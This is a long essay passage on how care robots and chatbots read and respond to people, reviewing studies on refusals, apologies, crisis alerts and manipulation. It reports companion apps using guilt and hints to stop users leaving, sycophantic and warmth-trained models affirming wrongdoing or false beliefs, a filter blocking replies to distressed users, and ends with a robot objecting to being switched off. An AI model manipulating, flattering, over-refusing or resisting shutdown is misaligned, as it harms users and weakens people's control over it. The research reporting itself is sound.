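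The models may have omitted steps partly because they disagreed with the clinicians about what the situation required. Rein and colleagues showed models their own replies beside replies that included a missing step, and asked which was better to send. For most of the marks they had lost, the models could identify which reply met the clinicians' criterion but did not prefer it. Sometimes they gave reasons why leaving the step out was right. The models may be wrong, or some criteria may be too demanding, and the experiment can't settle whose judgment of urgency should prevail.

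In the same tests, one system had a filter that sometimes blocked its entire reply, an extreme case of a badly chosen response. The filter blocked replies in 34.2% of conversations that followed a pattern of escalation, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Under a test that rewards refusal, each blocked reply would count as a success, even though a person in distress received no answer.

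### When people's words and their behaviour disagree

A machine that acts on how someone seems may override what she says. If it does this for her own good and without her agreement, it is being paternalistic.

When she says "yes" but flinches, the care robot can pause to ask her without being paternalistic. The flinch is a reason to doubt that the word expresses what she wants, and asking leaves the choice with her. But if she says "no" while smiling and leaning towards the chair, the robot would take that choice away by lifting her because she seems willing.

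The consequences of error partly explain this difference. Moving her by force because the robot wrongly dismissed her refusal is worse than leaving her in bed until she changes her mind. Her refusal also matters apart from these consequences, because she is entitled to turn down a lift that would do her good. A cue can therefore justify checking her agreement much more easily than it can justify ignoring her refusal.

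People usually know more about their own state than an observer does, which is a good reason to defer to what they say about themselves. If a machine gives more weight to its reading of a person's face than to the person's words, the people it misreads most will lose control over their care most often. People who expect a chatbot to alert others may also stop telling it the truth.

What people say can be a poor guide when they are ashamed, frightened or confused. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that someone with mania or paranoia may not realise that he is ill. He may talk to a chatbot about his grand plans or the people he thinks are persecuting him, and never mention his mental health. If the chatbot defers to everything he says, it may encourage him.

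Requests for writing raise the same difficulty. A novelist may ask for a character's farewell letter, and so may someone considering suicide. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and users in crisis. In August 2026 it reported that newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but would still help with creative writing about suicide even when the details suggested that the user was writing about herself. Axios' *Study* (2026) explains that a model may urge the user to seek support and provide the troubling text in the same reply.

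Refusing every request for such a letter would be paternalistic towards novelists, who probably far outnumber users in danger, but writing it without comment would ignore evidence of danger. The chatbot can usually avoid both problems by asking who the letter is for and how the user is feeling before it decides whether to write anything.

A person's answer to a direct question is further evidence, though not proof. Suppose the hypothetical detector has flagged 11,335 people and the chatbot asks each one whether they are thinking of suicide. Suppose 60% of those in danger say yes, and so do 2% of the others, perhaps because they misunderstood or were joking. Then about 80% of the people who say yes are in danger, which is much stronger grounds for action than the original alarm.

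About 5% of those who say no are in danger. That is too few to justify contacting anyone against their wishes, but it is still about 35 times the rate among all users. The chatbot should accept the denial and keep helping, while staying alert and making it easy to return to the subject.

Sometimes a machine can ask for permission before a crisis begins. On a calm day, a resident can tell the home that the robot should fetch a nurse whenever she seems frightened, even if she says she is fine. If the robot later does so, it overrides what she says at that moment but follows a decision she made earlier. She should be able to cancel the instruction on another calm day.

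### Handing over to a human

Asking is less useful when the answer is unreliable. Suppose that half of the unwilling residents say "yes" again when the robot asks, out of politeness or because they think refusing is pointless. Asking then has an expected loss of 1 + 5*p*, because half of the unwanted lifts still go ahead. Suppose also that calling a nurse has a loss of 4 and always reveals what the resident wants. The robot should then ask when *p* is between 20% and 60%, and call the nurse when it is higher. It would ask after an ordinary flinch (39%), but call the nurse if a resident who refused yesterday flinches today (75%).

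Calling the nurse takes longer than asking the resident, but the nurse may know that the resident has a sore shoulder or never complains to machines, and she has the authority to postpone the lift. Because she may take several minutes to arrive, the robot must be able to wait safely, with its arms drawn back and nobody suspended in the air.

Handing cases over to human reviewers is hardest for chatbots with many users. With a billion users, the hypothetical detector would raise more than 11 million alarms a week. If each took ten minutes to review, the company would need about 47,000 full-time reviewers. It could instead use a much stricter cut-off, which would miss more people, or offer the service to a smaller group.

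OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional feature that lets adults choose someone the company may notify if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* describes the steps. The chosen person must first accept the invitation. If the system later detects a serious risk, it warns the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to contact that person directly and suggests ways to begin the conversation. A small team of trained people then aims to review the case within an hour. The contact receives a message only if the reviewers agree that the risk is serious, and the message doesn't include the transcript.

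This design answers much of the worry about paternalism, because the user agreed in advance and chose who would be told. Human review should also reduce false alarms, although OpenAI accepts that some notifications may not reflect what the person is going through. But the feature does nothing for people who haven't set it up. In September, NPR (2026) found that the app didn't mention it to a new user, and that ChatGPT at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said adoption was good but gave no figures.

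Teenagers have a weaker claim to be left alone, and ChatGPT can notify their parents. This can also go wrong, for instance if a parent is causing the distress, and the alerts may not arrive. In tests for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and none of these conversations produced an alert. Raj reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* that wider testing over several weeks produced four alerts, some of them hours or days late.

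OpenAI disputes the result, saying that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have ended too soon. The institute replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* adds that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. A deliberately strict threshold could explain that pattern, but so could a fault or a delay in activation, and the tests don't show which is responsible.

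A strict threshold for telling parents might be defensible, given how many alarms would be false. The results for naming a crisis hotline, a much gentler response, are harder to defend. The institute also tried 201 prompts that clinical experts had judged to need crisis resources. According to Raj, 33% of replies named a crisis hotline before the teen version launched, and 23% did afterwards.

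## Responding in ways people understand

Wallach's definition of sociability has two halves, and the second is responding with cues that others understand. When the care robot pauses, the resident has to be able to tell that it is waiting for her answer. She also needs a cue before the robot lifts her, because she can object in time only if she knows the lift is coming.

### Gaze, gesture and movement

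In *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*, Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues (2005) measured how much such cues help when people depend on a robot to do a job. Their robot, Leonardo, was an expressive humanoid that did not speak. Each participant had to teach it the names of three coloured buttons by pointing and talking, check that it knew them, and then get it to switch them all on. No hidden operator controlled Leonardo, so it made real mistakes when its cameras missed a pointing gesture or its software misrecognised a phrase.

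In one version, Leonardo's eyes followed the participant and moved to whichever button they pointed at. Leonardo also shrugged and looked puzzled when it failed to understand. In the other version, it stared straight ahead except just before pressing or pointing at a button, and it showed what it knew only by nodding or shaking its head when someone asked. The table gives the average time in seconds people took to finish the task.

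| Errors during the task | With gaze and puzzled looks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 64 | 82 |
| 2 to 4 | 119 | 184 |
| More than 4 | 118 | 401 |
| All participants | 101 | 175 |

The cues saved 18 seconds when nearly everything went well and almost five minutes when a lot went wrong. A participant who pointed at the blue button could see that Leonardo was still looking at the red one and correct the mistake at once. Without that cue, the participant noticed the mistake only when Leonardo later pressed the wrong button, and then had to work out which earlier step had failed.

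The cues also helped people take turns. People tended to keep pointing until Leonardo looked at the right button, and to lower their hands when it looked back at them. When Leonardo gave no sign of confusion, they couldn't tell whether it was silent because it was slow, had missed its turn or had not understood. A resident faces the same uncertainty when the care robot's arms stop in mid-air.

Breazeal and colleagues could use the videos of only 18 people, nine for each version, so some rows of the table depend on very few people. The participants found the robot with the extra cues easier to understand but did not rate working with it as more effective. The comparison also does not show that the cues have to be humanlike, since a lamp that lit up beside the button Leonardo had registered might have worked as well as a glance.

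*Robot nonverbal behavior improves task performance in difficult collaborations* (Admoni, Weng and colleagues, 2016) later found a similar pattern. Some people in the study had a harder version of a task, with more steps to memorise or with interruptions. The robot's nonverbal behaviour made little difference to the easy version, but in the hard versions it helped people remember the steps more accurately and finish sooner. A resident may likewise hardly need the robot's cues during a routine lift but need them when she changes her mind halfway through.

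A false cue can be worse than no cue. In one session, Leonardo nodded by accident after the participant named a button. The participant thought the robot had learned the name, and took longer than usual to discover that it hadn't. A care robot should therefore nod only when its software has registered what the resident said. If its eyes follow her face but its software isn't interpreting her expression, she will think it has noticed things it has missed.

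The robot's movements are cues too. Roboticists call a movement legible if an onlooker can tell early on what it is for. Suppose the resident thinks the robot is equally likely to be reaching for a blanket or for her waist, to lift her. If both movements start the same way, she learns nothing from the first second. But if the arms start by swinging wide nine times as often before a lift as before fetching a blanket, then after seeing them swing wide for one second, she can be 90% sure that a lift is coming.

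That second can determine whether her objection comes in time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the arms reach her after 4 seconds, that she needs 1.5 seconds to say no, and that the robot needs half a second to stop. She then has 2 seconds to recognise that it is about to lift her. If a direct path makes this clear only after 3 seconds, her "no" comes too late, while the wide swing leaves her a second to spare. Moving along the direct path at half speed would give her just enough time, but she would have to watch the arms approach for twice as long. Neither solution helps a resident who sees poorly, so the robot should also say what it is about to do.

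### How to refuse

Suppose a visitor tells the robot to lift his mother, who is pulling away from its arms. The robot should refuse, but by refusing it tells him, perhaps in front of her, that he has asked for something wrong. Engineers have built robots that can manage simple conversations like this. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why and how robots should say 'no'* that the phrasing of the refusal matters.

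The best-known theory of why refusing is delicate comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's 1987 book on politeness. It starts from "face", the public self-image that everyone wants to protect. Negative face is a person's claim to act freely and without imposition, and positive face is the wish that other people approve of them and of what they want. An order threatens the negative face of the person who receives it. A moral refusal threatens the positive face of the person who gave the order, because it expresses disapproval of what they wanted.

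Brown and Levinson estimate the weight of such a threat with a simple sum:

*W* = *D*(S, H) + *P*(H, S) + *R*

*D* is the social distance between the speaker S and the hearer H, *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* is how large an imposition their culture considers the act. As the weight rises, people move from plain statements to softened ones, then to hints, and finally to saying nothing. Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, so the scores below, from 1 to 5, only illustrate how the formula works.

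| Request that the robot refuses | Distance | Hearer's power | Imposition | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A resident it helps every day asks for the answers to the weekly quiz | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| A visitor it has never met tells it to lift his mother, who is pulling away | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| The manager tells it to record that a resident agreed to a bath she had refused | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 |

This formula implies that the robot should refuse the manager most gently, although his request is the worst of the three. If the robot only hints that the record could perhaps wait, he may think it has agreed. The formula accounts for how much a refusal will sting, but not how clear it has to be.

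Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, proposed that a robot's refusal should threaten a person's face in proportion to how wrong the request is. They tested this with videos of a Pepper robot teaching two students the game Battleship. One student leaves the room to take a phone call. The other then asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot either asks whether the student is sure about making such a request or rebukes the student by saying that the request is wrong.

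Each of the 58 participants saw all four combinations. They found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint, and this was the only combination that clearly made them like the robot less. They thought the rebuke was about right for the wallet and the question was about right for the hint. They found the question too mild for the wallet, though the evidence was weaker. They rated the robot's politeness at about 67 for that answer, on a scale where 50 was ideal, but they had already rated it at 60 before anyone asked the robot for anything.

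Jackson and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the gentle side. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep the robot likeable, but with the manager's request, the greater danger is that he misses the refusal. Reassuringly, people thought it equally wrong for the robot to look in the wallet whether it had answered with the question or the rebuke, so the milder answer did not make the request seem more acceptable. However, the participants were judging a video, and the robot had not rebuked any of them personally.

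Both of Pepper's answers also made its objection clear, but a robot that asks for clarification can seem willing to comply. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, point out that many robots ask for clarification as soon as an instruction is ambiguous, before any moral reasoning takes place. If a visitor says "bring me her pills" and the robot asks "the white ones or the blue ones?", it implies that it is willing to bring them. Earlier research had found that such questions can weaken people's own sense of the norm involved. The robot should therefore consider whether it may carry out the instruction before it asks which pills the visitor means.

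A refusal can also give the wrong reason. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues studied requests that a robot had both moral and practical reasons to refuse. In their videos, someone tells a small Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The cup is empty or contains water or hot coffee. The 97 participants watched three such requests each and chose the best of four refusals for each.

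| Reason given in the refusal | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| The act would be wrong | 132 |
| The act would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 |
| No reason | 20 |

In 89% of cases, people wanted the robot to say that the act was wrong, and this hardly changed with the contents of the cup or the difficulty of the task. They split almost evenly on whether it should also mention its limited ability. Some thought that mentioning it distracted from the moral point, while others thought it would discourage further requests. Hanson and colleagues had told everyone beforehand what the robot could do, so participants needed that information less than a real user might. Participants also rated even the empty-cup case as fairly wrong, at 4.7 on a scale of 1 to 7, so the result may not hold for trivial matters.

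If the robot tells the visitor that lifting his mother is not possible at the moment, he may wait for someone to fix the problem and then ask again. If it says that it won't lift her while she is pulling away, he knows that he has to talk to her.

### Justifications and apologies

Sometimes the robot will have to account for something it has done. Malle and Scheutz write that people expect different accounts of intentional and accidental norm violations. If the robot broke a norm on purpose, it should give the reasons that justified doing so. If it broke one by accident, it should give the causes that excuse it, and people will also ask what it could and should have done differently.

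A justification explains an action and also names the norm behind it. Suppose the robot stopped a lift halfway and made a resident late for her granddaughter's visit. "My sensors registered resistance" would explain why it stopped, while "You were pulling away, and I shouldn't move you against your will" would justify stopping. Malle and Phillips compared the two kinds of response in 2023, in dilemmas where acting and not acting could both break a norm. Hanson and colleagues report that justifications in that study reduced blame and preserved trust in a way that correct but purely causal explanations did not.

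*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports the same advantage in three experiments with 3,596 participants. People who thought the robot had made the wrong choice still blamed it, but its justification persuaded them that it could generally make trustworthy decisions. This is useful for a robot that has to serve people who disagree with one another. However, a fluent system could invent a noble reason after the fact and earn trust it doesn't deserve, so a robot should name a norm only if that norm affected its decision.

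The reason also has to be believable coming from a machine. Andrew Vonasch of the University of Canterbury and his colleagues studied offers that seem too generous, such as a cookie that comes with two dollars. People tend to suspect a hidden catch in such an offer when they hear no good reason for it. In the experiment, a person or robot explained the offer by saying they had been eating cookies with friends. People found this implausible from a robot, were more suspicious of a hidden catch, trusted the robot less and accepted the offer less often. A care robot that says it knows how a sore shoulder feels may arouse similar suspicion.

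People seem to forgive errors more readily than choices. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), participants encountered a hazard while working with a human or robot partner. The partner said either that it had failed to detect the hazard or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the error restored trust in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining the choice restored trust only in its ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

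This need not contradict the findings on justification. The partner had put the mission ahead of safety, which is a poor reason to give someone who has just faced the danger, whereas the justifications in the other experiments appealed to norms and values and were judged by observers.

The difference between errors and choices gives designers a reason to be evasive. Under the 10% threshold, the care robot did not ask the resident who flinches at any touch before lifting her. Suppose she was unwilling and complains. Saying "I didn't notice" would probably restore more of her trust than the truth would, but it would be false, because the robot noticed her flinch and followed a threshold that the care home had chosen. The honest explanation is that the robot saw her flinch, thought she was probably willing and should have asked. The care home should take responsibility for the threshold.

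An apology may not restore trust if a robot keeps making mistakes. In *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*, Wadley (2023) describes a University of Michigan study in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises were tested, and none fully restored people's trust after a robot had made three mistakes. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found in a laboratory study, *Would You Trust Me Now?*, that denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, whether the robot had been incompetent or had lacked integrity. However, no single response is best everywhere. In *I dont believe you*, Sebo (2019) found that the effect of a repair strategy depended on how the experiment framed the violation.

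Compensation looks the most promising. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly broke people's trust during a shared task. Of the responses tested, compensation was the most effective at raising trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again, and at reducing their discomfort. It requires the robot to do something, whereas the four responses in the Michigan study were all things a robot could say. The care robot could compensate the resident by asking her before every lift from then on. A chatbot that forgets each conversation can't keep a promise to do better in later ones.

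### Blame, empathy and rising emotion

A robot may also have to judge what people do. Malle and Scheutz imagine one that says a man "deserves a significant amount of blame" for hitting a child in the face. The judgment is correct, but stating it so flatly could upset the listener. People expect one another to condemn serious wrongs with visible concern or outrage, so someone who reports an assault without emotion seems not to care, and that lack of concern may itself break a norm. Malle and Scheutz therefore suggest that robots may need to vary how intensely they express moral judgments.

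A robot that sounds outraged, however, may be displaying a feeling it doesn't have. Malle and Scheutz describe how it can show concern through its actions instead, since people judge whether someone cares largely by what that person attends to, prioritises and helps with. If the care robot sees a carer slap a resident, it can drop its other tasks, call the nurse in charge and stay with the resident. It can speak urgently without claiming to feel angry. It should sometimes keep milder criticism to itself, because people may not accept moral criticism from a low-status machine, but Malle and Scheutz make an exception when safety is at stake.

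Conversation makes this balance harder to keep, because the other person's mood changes from one turn to the next. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five chatbots on 298 scenarios, most of them involving some wrongdoing or moral difficulty. In one, a man breaks things in a shop while high on pills and leaves without paying. A language model played the user, with a persona that specified his attitudes, his emotional vocabulary and what he seemed to want from the conversation.

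Each chatbot talked with each simulated user twice, producing 2,980 conversations. The user followed only his persona in one conversation and also had instructions to escalate in the other. When escalating, he began tentatively, distanced himself from responsibility, grew angry, challenged the chatbot and finally insisted wearily on his position.

The chatbots scored higher for respectful tone than for empathy or ethical guidance. On a scale of 1 to 10, GPT-4o, which was also the judge, scored 8.4 for respectful tone, 7.4 for empathy and 7.2 for ethical guidance. Llama 3 8B scored 7.8, 6.5 and 6.6 on the same three measures. A version of Llama 3 with extra training in emotional support scored slightly higher for empathy, at 6.8, but lower for guidance, at 6.4. The small model Cosmo-3B scored much lower on all three, at 4.6, 4.2 and 3.9.

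Deng and colleagues then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for breakdowns. Escalation raised the share of conversations with at least one breakdown from 64% to 77% for GPT-4o, from 79% to 91% for Llama 3 and from 91% to 96% for Llama 2. The other two models had breakdowns in more than 96% of conversations with or without escalation. The table shows how often each type occurred with GPT-4o, and a single conversation could contain several types.

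| Type of breakdown | What the chatbot does | Without escalation | With escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal looping | Repeats the same refusal whatever the user says | 10% | 10% |
| Escalation mismatch | Stays flat or generic as the user becomes more emotional | 47% | 51% |
| Superficial empathy | Offers stock sympathy, then a generic reply or a lecture | 28% | 26% |
| Inconsistent guidance | Changes its moral position without giving a reason | 13% | 22% |
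| Collusion with minimisation | Agrees that the harm hardly matters | 9% | 17% |
| Responsibility deflection | Offers general support or a referral and avoids the question of responsibility | 13% | 19% |
| Shallow moralising | Praises virtues in the abstract and ignores the details | 20% | 24% |
| Trade-off between empathy and guidance | Sympathises at the cost of moral clarity, or states a rule and ignores the user's feelings | 54% | 68% |

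Escalation mainly affected GPT-4o's moral guidance. GPT-4o became almost twice as likely to agree that the harm hardly mattered, a lapse close to sycophancy, and it changed its position more often. Escalation barely changed how often the model repeated refusals or offered stock sympathy. The trade-off between empathy and guidance was the most common breakdown and increased the most.

The replies to the man in the shop show both sides of that trade-off. When he says that one vase doesn't matter, a chatbot concedes that it may not feel like much, which weakens its own point. When he asks whether it was his fault, given that the pills had made him lose control, another chatbot replies that illegal behaviour can never be justified. That reply is cold in the way Malle and Scheutz warned about, and it doesn't answer his question.

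The breakdown rates probably overstate how often the chatbots fail. A single lapse anywhere in a conversation counts, and across the five models, 84% of the conversations based on harmless scenarios contained one even without escalation. Human reviewers accepted 92% of the labels in a sample, but they often disagreed about which labels were wrong. GPT-4o's scores for ethical guidance correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.34, compared with 0.65 for empathy). The increase in breakdowns under escalation is better evidence, because the scenarios, personas and judge were the same with and without it. All five chatbots are now old and the users were simulated, so the rates don't show how often current models fail with real people.

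Deng and colleagues recommend that a chatbot express empathy and give moral guidance in the same reply, and that it follow a refusal with something the user can do. The chatbot could accept that the man was not fully in control, point out that the shopkeeper still has to pay for the damage, and suggest that he phone the shop. If he then threatened to do it again, the chatbot should become firmer, and if he admitted that the amount he was taking frightened him, it should become gentler. This seems sensible, but the experiment did not test whether it works.

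### Signals across cultures

Leonardo nodded for yes and shook its head for no, but in Bulgaria these gestures traditionally mean the opposite. The meaning of eye contact also varies. Many people take it as a sign of attention, but in some communities younger people show respect to elders by looking down. A care robot that looks steadily at residents while it waits for their answers could therefore seem attentive to some and disrespectful to others.

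Culture also affects how a refusal should be worded, because *R* in Brown and Levinson's formula depends on how large an imposition the act is in a given society. Hanson and colleagues cite research showing that cultural context and gender norms make it harder to choose how strong a refusal should be. Both they and Jackson and colleagues recruited only people in the United States, and Breazeal and colleagues recruited participants on a local campus. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how people in Japan or Nigeria would take the same rebuke or glance.

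In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle says a robot should learn the norms of its own community, as a newborn child does. He adds that a robot's limited role makes this easier, since one that works in a home for the elderly doesn't need to know how to behave in a kindergarten.

But a single care home may have residents and staff who grew up on several continents, so "its community" may not settle how the robot should look at somebody. A community's expectations can also be unfair. Hanson and colleagues cite evidence that a robot may reinforce sexist stereotypes if it closely follows people's expectations of a polite refusal. If visitors expect a robot with a woman's voice to give way more meekly, meeting that expectation would reinforce the stereotype and make the robot's refusals easier to ignore.

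Even a machine that knows local manners well might behave inappropriately. *Social appropriateness in HMI* points out that findings about what is appropriate between people may not apply to machines. A resident may welcome a nurse's steady gaze but dislike the robot's, because she knows its eyes are cameras.

The home can reduce this guesswork by showing each new resident how the robot signals that it is about to move, has stopped or is waiting for her answer. If she misreads a signal or finds it rude, the staff can choose another.

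## When social skill is used against the person

A machine can fully meet Wallach's definition of sociability and still treat someone badly. A user might tell a companion app, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner, that it is time to go. The app recognises the goodbye and replies that it exists only for her, and she understands the reply. This exchange meets the definition, which sets no condition on the response's purpose. Better recognition can make things worse. Software that can tell when a care-home resident is lonely could suggest a call to her daughter, or it could choose that moment to sell her something.

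### Why people respond to a machine's cues

A machine's social cues can do harm because people respond to them. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass of Stanford University and his colleagues showed that people respond this way even to a plain desktop computer. In *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass and colleagues, 1999), 30 people did a task with a text-based computer and then rated its performance, either on the same computer, on paper, or on a second, identical computer. Those who used the same computer gave it higher and more uniform ratings, much as people are kinder about a colleague's work when talking to him directly. A second experiment, with 30 people and computers that spoke, had the same result.

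Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) found in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* that a minimal set of cues was enough to give computers a dominant or submissive personality. Their 48 participants responded to these personalities as they would to similar ones in people.

Nass and his colleagues summed up such findings in the phrase "computers are social actors". They thought that computers, by using words, interacting with people and doing jobs usually done by a person, trigger habits people have learned with one another and apply without thinking. The participants did not believe that computers have feelings, and they firmly denied having treated them socially. Reminding people that they are dealing with a machine may therefore protect them very little.

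People's habit of treating computers socially has limits. In *Media Inequality in Conversation* (Shechtman and Horowitz, 2003), all participants talked to the same scripted program, but those who thought a person in the next room was answering put much more effort into building a relationship. When researchers repeated some of the early experiments about 30 years later, people no longer treated desktop computers socially. But those later results are weak evidence about chatbots, because a chatbot that remembers a user's birthday and asks how she slept gives many more social cues than a desktop computer.

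### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, which lets the app detect that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12–23% of conversations from three sources, and more often in longer conversations.

To see how apps use that moment, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations with each of six companion apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four messages with the app, said goodbye and recorded the reply. Five of the apps used some form of emotional manipulation, in a combined 374 of 1,000 conversations. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.ai and 14% for Chai. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did.

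The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies, except that the neutral reply was slightly different. They rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

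| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care." | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something withheld | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
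| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The hint made them curious, and the other replies made some of them angry enough to answer back, but enjoyment wasn't the reason they stayed. In a sample of conversations that continued, 75% of people repeated that they wanted to leave and 43% answered politely. After a chatbot "grabbed" one person's arm, he told it he might be back after eight in the evening.

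The hint was the most effective tactic and the one people minded least. It kept them about six times as long as a neutral goodbye without making them more inclined to quit. A company that tracked only cancellations would drop the clinging messages and keep the hints, so customer complaints can't be relied on to stop this kind of manipulation.

The measured harm is small: less than a minute and a half of someone's time. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't depend on an established bond. Nobody has tested whether it works better after months. The audit doesn't show that the companies planned these replies. Users write many of the characters on such apps, and a model trained on romantic fiction may produce a clingy lover without instructions. However, Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave, and a company that keeps such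 replies in place still profits from them.

### Agreement that people prefer

Agreement rarely puts people off, unlike clinging messages. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 models, including GPT-4o, with advice from people. On average, the models affirmed what the user had done 49% more often than people did.

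One of their tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Another test used statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature. When the models took a clear position on these, they affirmed the conduct 47% of the time. The models are now old, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

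Three experiments with 2,405 people measured how being affirmed or criticised affects users. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model over eight turns. Those whose model affirmed them rated themselves 25% more in the right than those whose model was critical, and were 10% less willing to apologise, take the first step or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, at 43–62% for feeling in the right and 21–28% for willingness to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation.

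Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out a neutral reply weakens the comparison. They left it out because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite, rather than from affirmation making them less so. Also, nobody had established who was at fault in the live conversations, and someone who did nothing wrong may have no reason to apologise.

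An earlier version, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), contained two of the three experiments. They added the third in 2026 to test whether it helps to know that a machine wrote the reply. People who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower, but it swayed them just as much. People's judgment of the quarrel depended on whether the reply took their side, and a friendly, humanlike tone made no difference.

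People also rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return for advice. This gives developers a reason to tolerate sycophancy, and training can amplify it. If users prefer the flattering reply in 55 out of 100 comparisons, a model that has learned to give whichever reply earns the higher average rating may flatter them almost every time.

### Warmth and accuracy

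A warm tone didn't change people's judgment in those experiments, but training a model to be warm may change its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and rewrote each reply to sound warmer while keeping its content. They trained five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They then tested the original and warm versions on questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

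*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) gives the final results. The original models were wrong on 4–35% of questions, depending on the task, and warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was larger for people who might most need a reliable answer, at 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him gently, while the warm one sympathises and tells him he is right.

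To check whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so the training itself did not seem to be the cause.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three open models on nearly 16,000 conversations, once with the tone left unchanged and once with a warm tone. On a test of school mathematics, Llama lost 14 points after training on the unchanged conversations but gained 2 after training on the warm ones. On a test of common falsehoods, it lost 9 points either way. Much of the damage therefore came from training the models on casual chat and then testing them on something else. The study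 used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues did, which may be why training on unchanged conversations did damage here when Ibrahim and colleagues' cold-tone training did not.

Shi and colleagues then trained the models on examples closer to the tests. One version of the examples used a warm tone throughout. The other used a tone that was direct for mathematics, firm when a user pressed for agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Most of the losses shrank or disappeared with either version. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the three models still lost 23, 9 and 13 points when trained on the warm version. With the varied version, two of them lost 8 and 6 points and the third gained 20.

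Warmth is only part of the cause of the errors, but using it everywhere seems to make a model less honest under pressure. A tutoring program can be gentle about a pupil's frustration and still tell her plainly that her answer is wrong. Varying the tone is only a partial remedy. On a separate test of sycophancy, it raised the share of Llama's answers that resisted the user's view from under 4% to under 10%.

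### A robot that asks to stay on

The harms so far involve words on a screen, but a robot's cues can also interfere with people's control over it, as Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) found in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* They had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes planning a week with a small Nao robot and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with others. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them they could switch it off if they liked.

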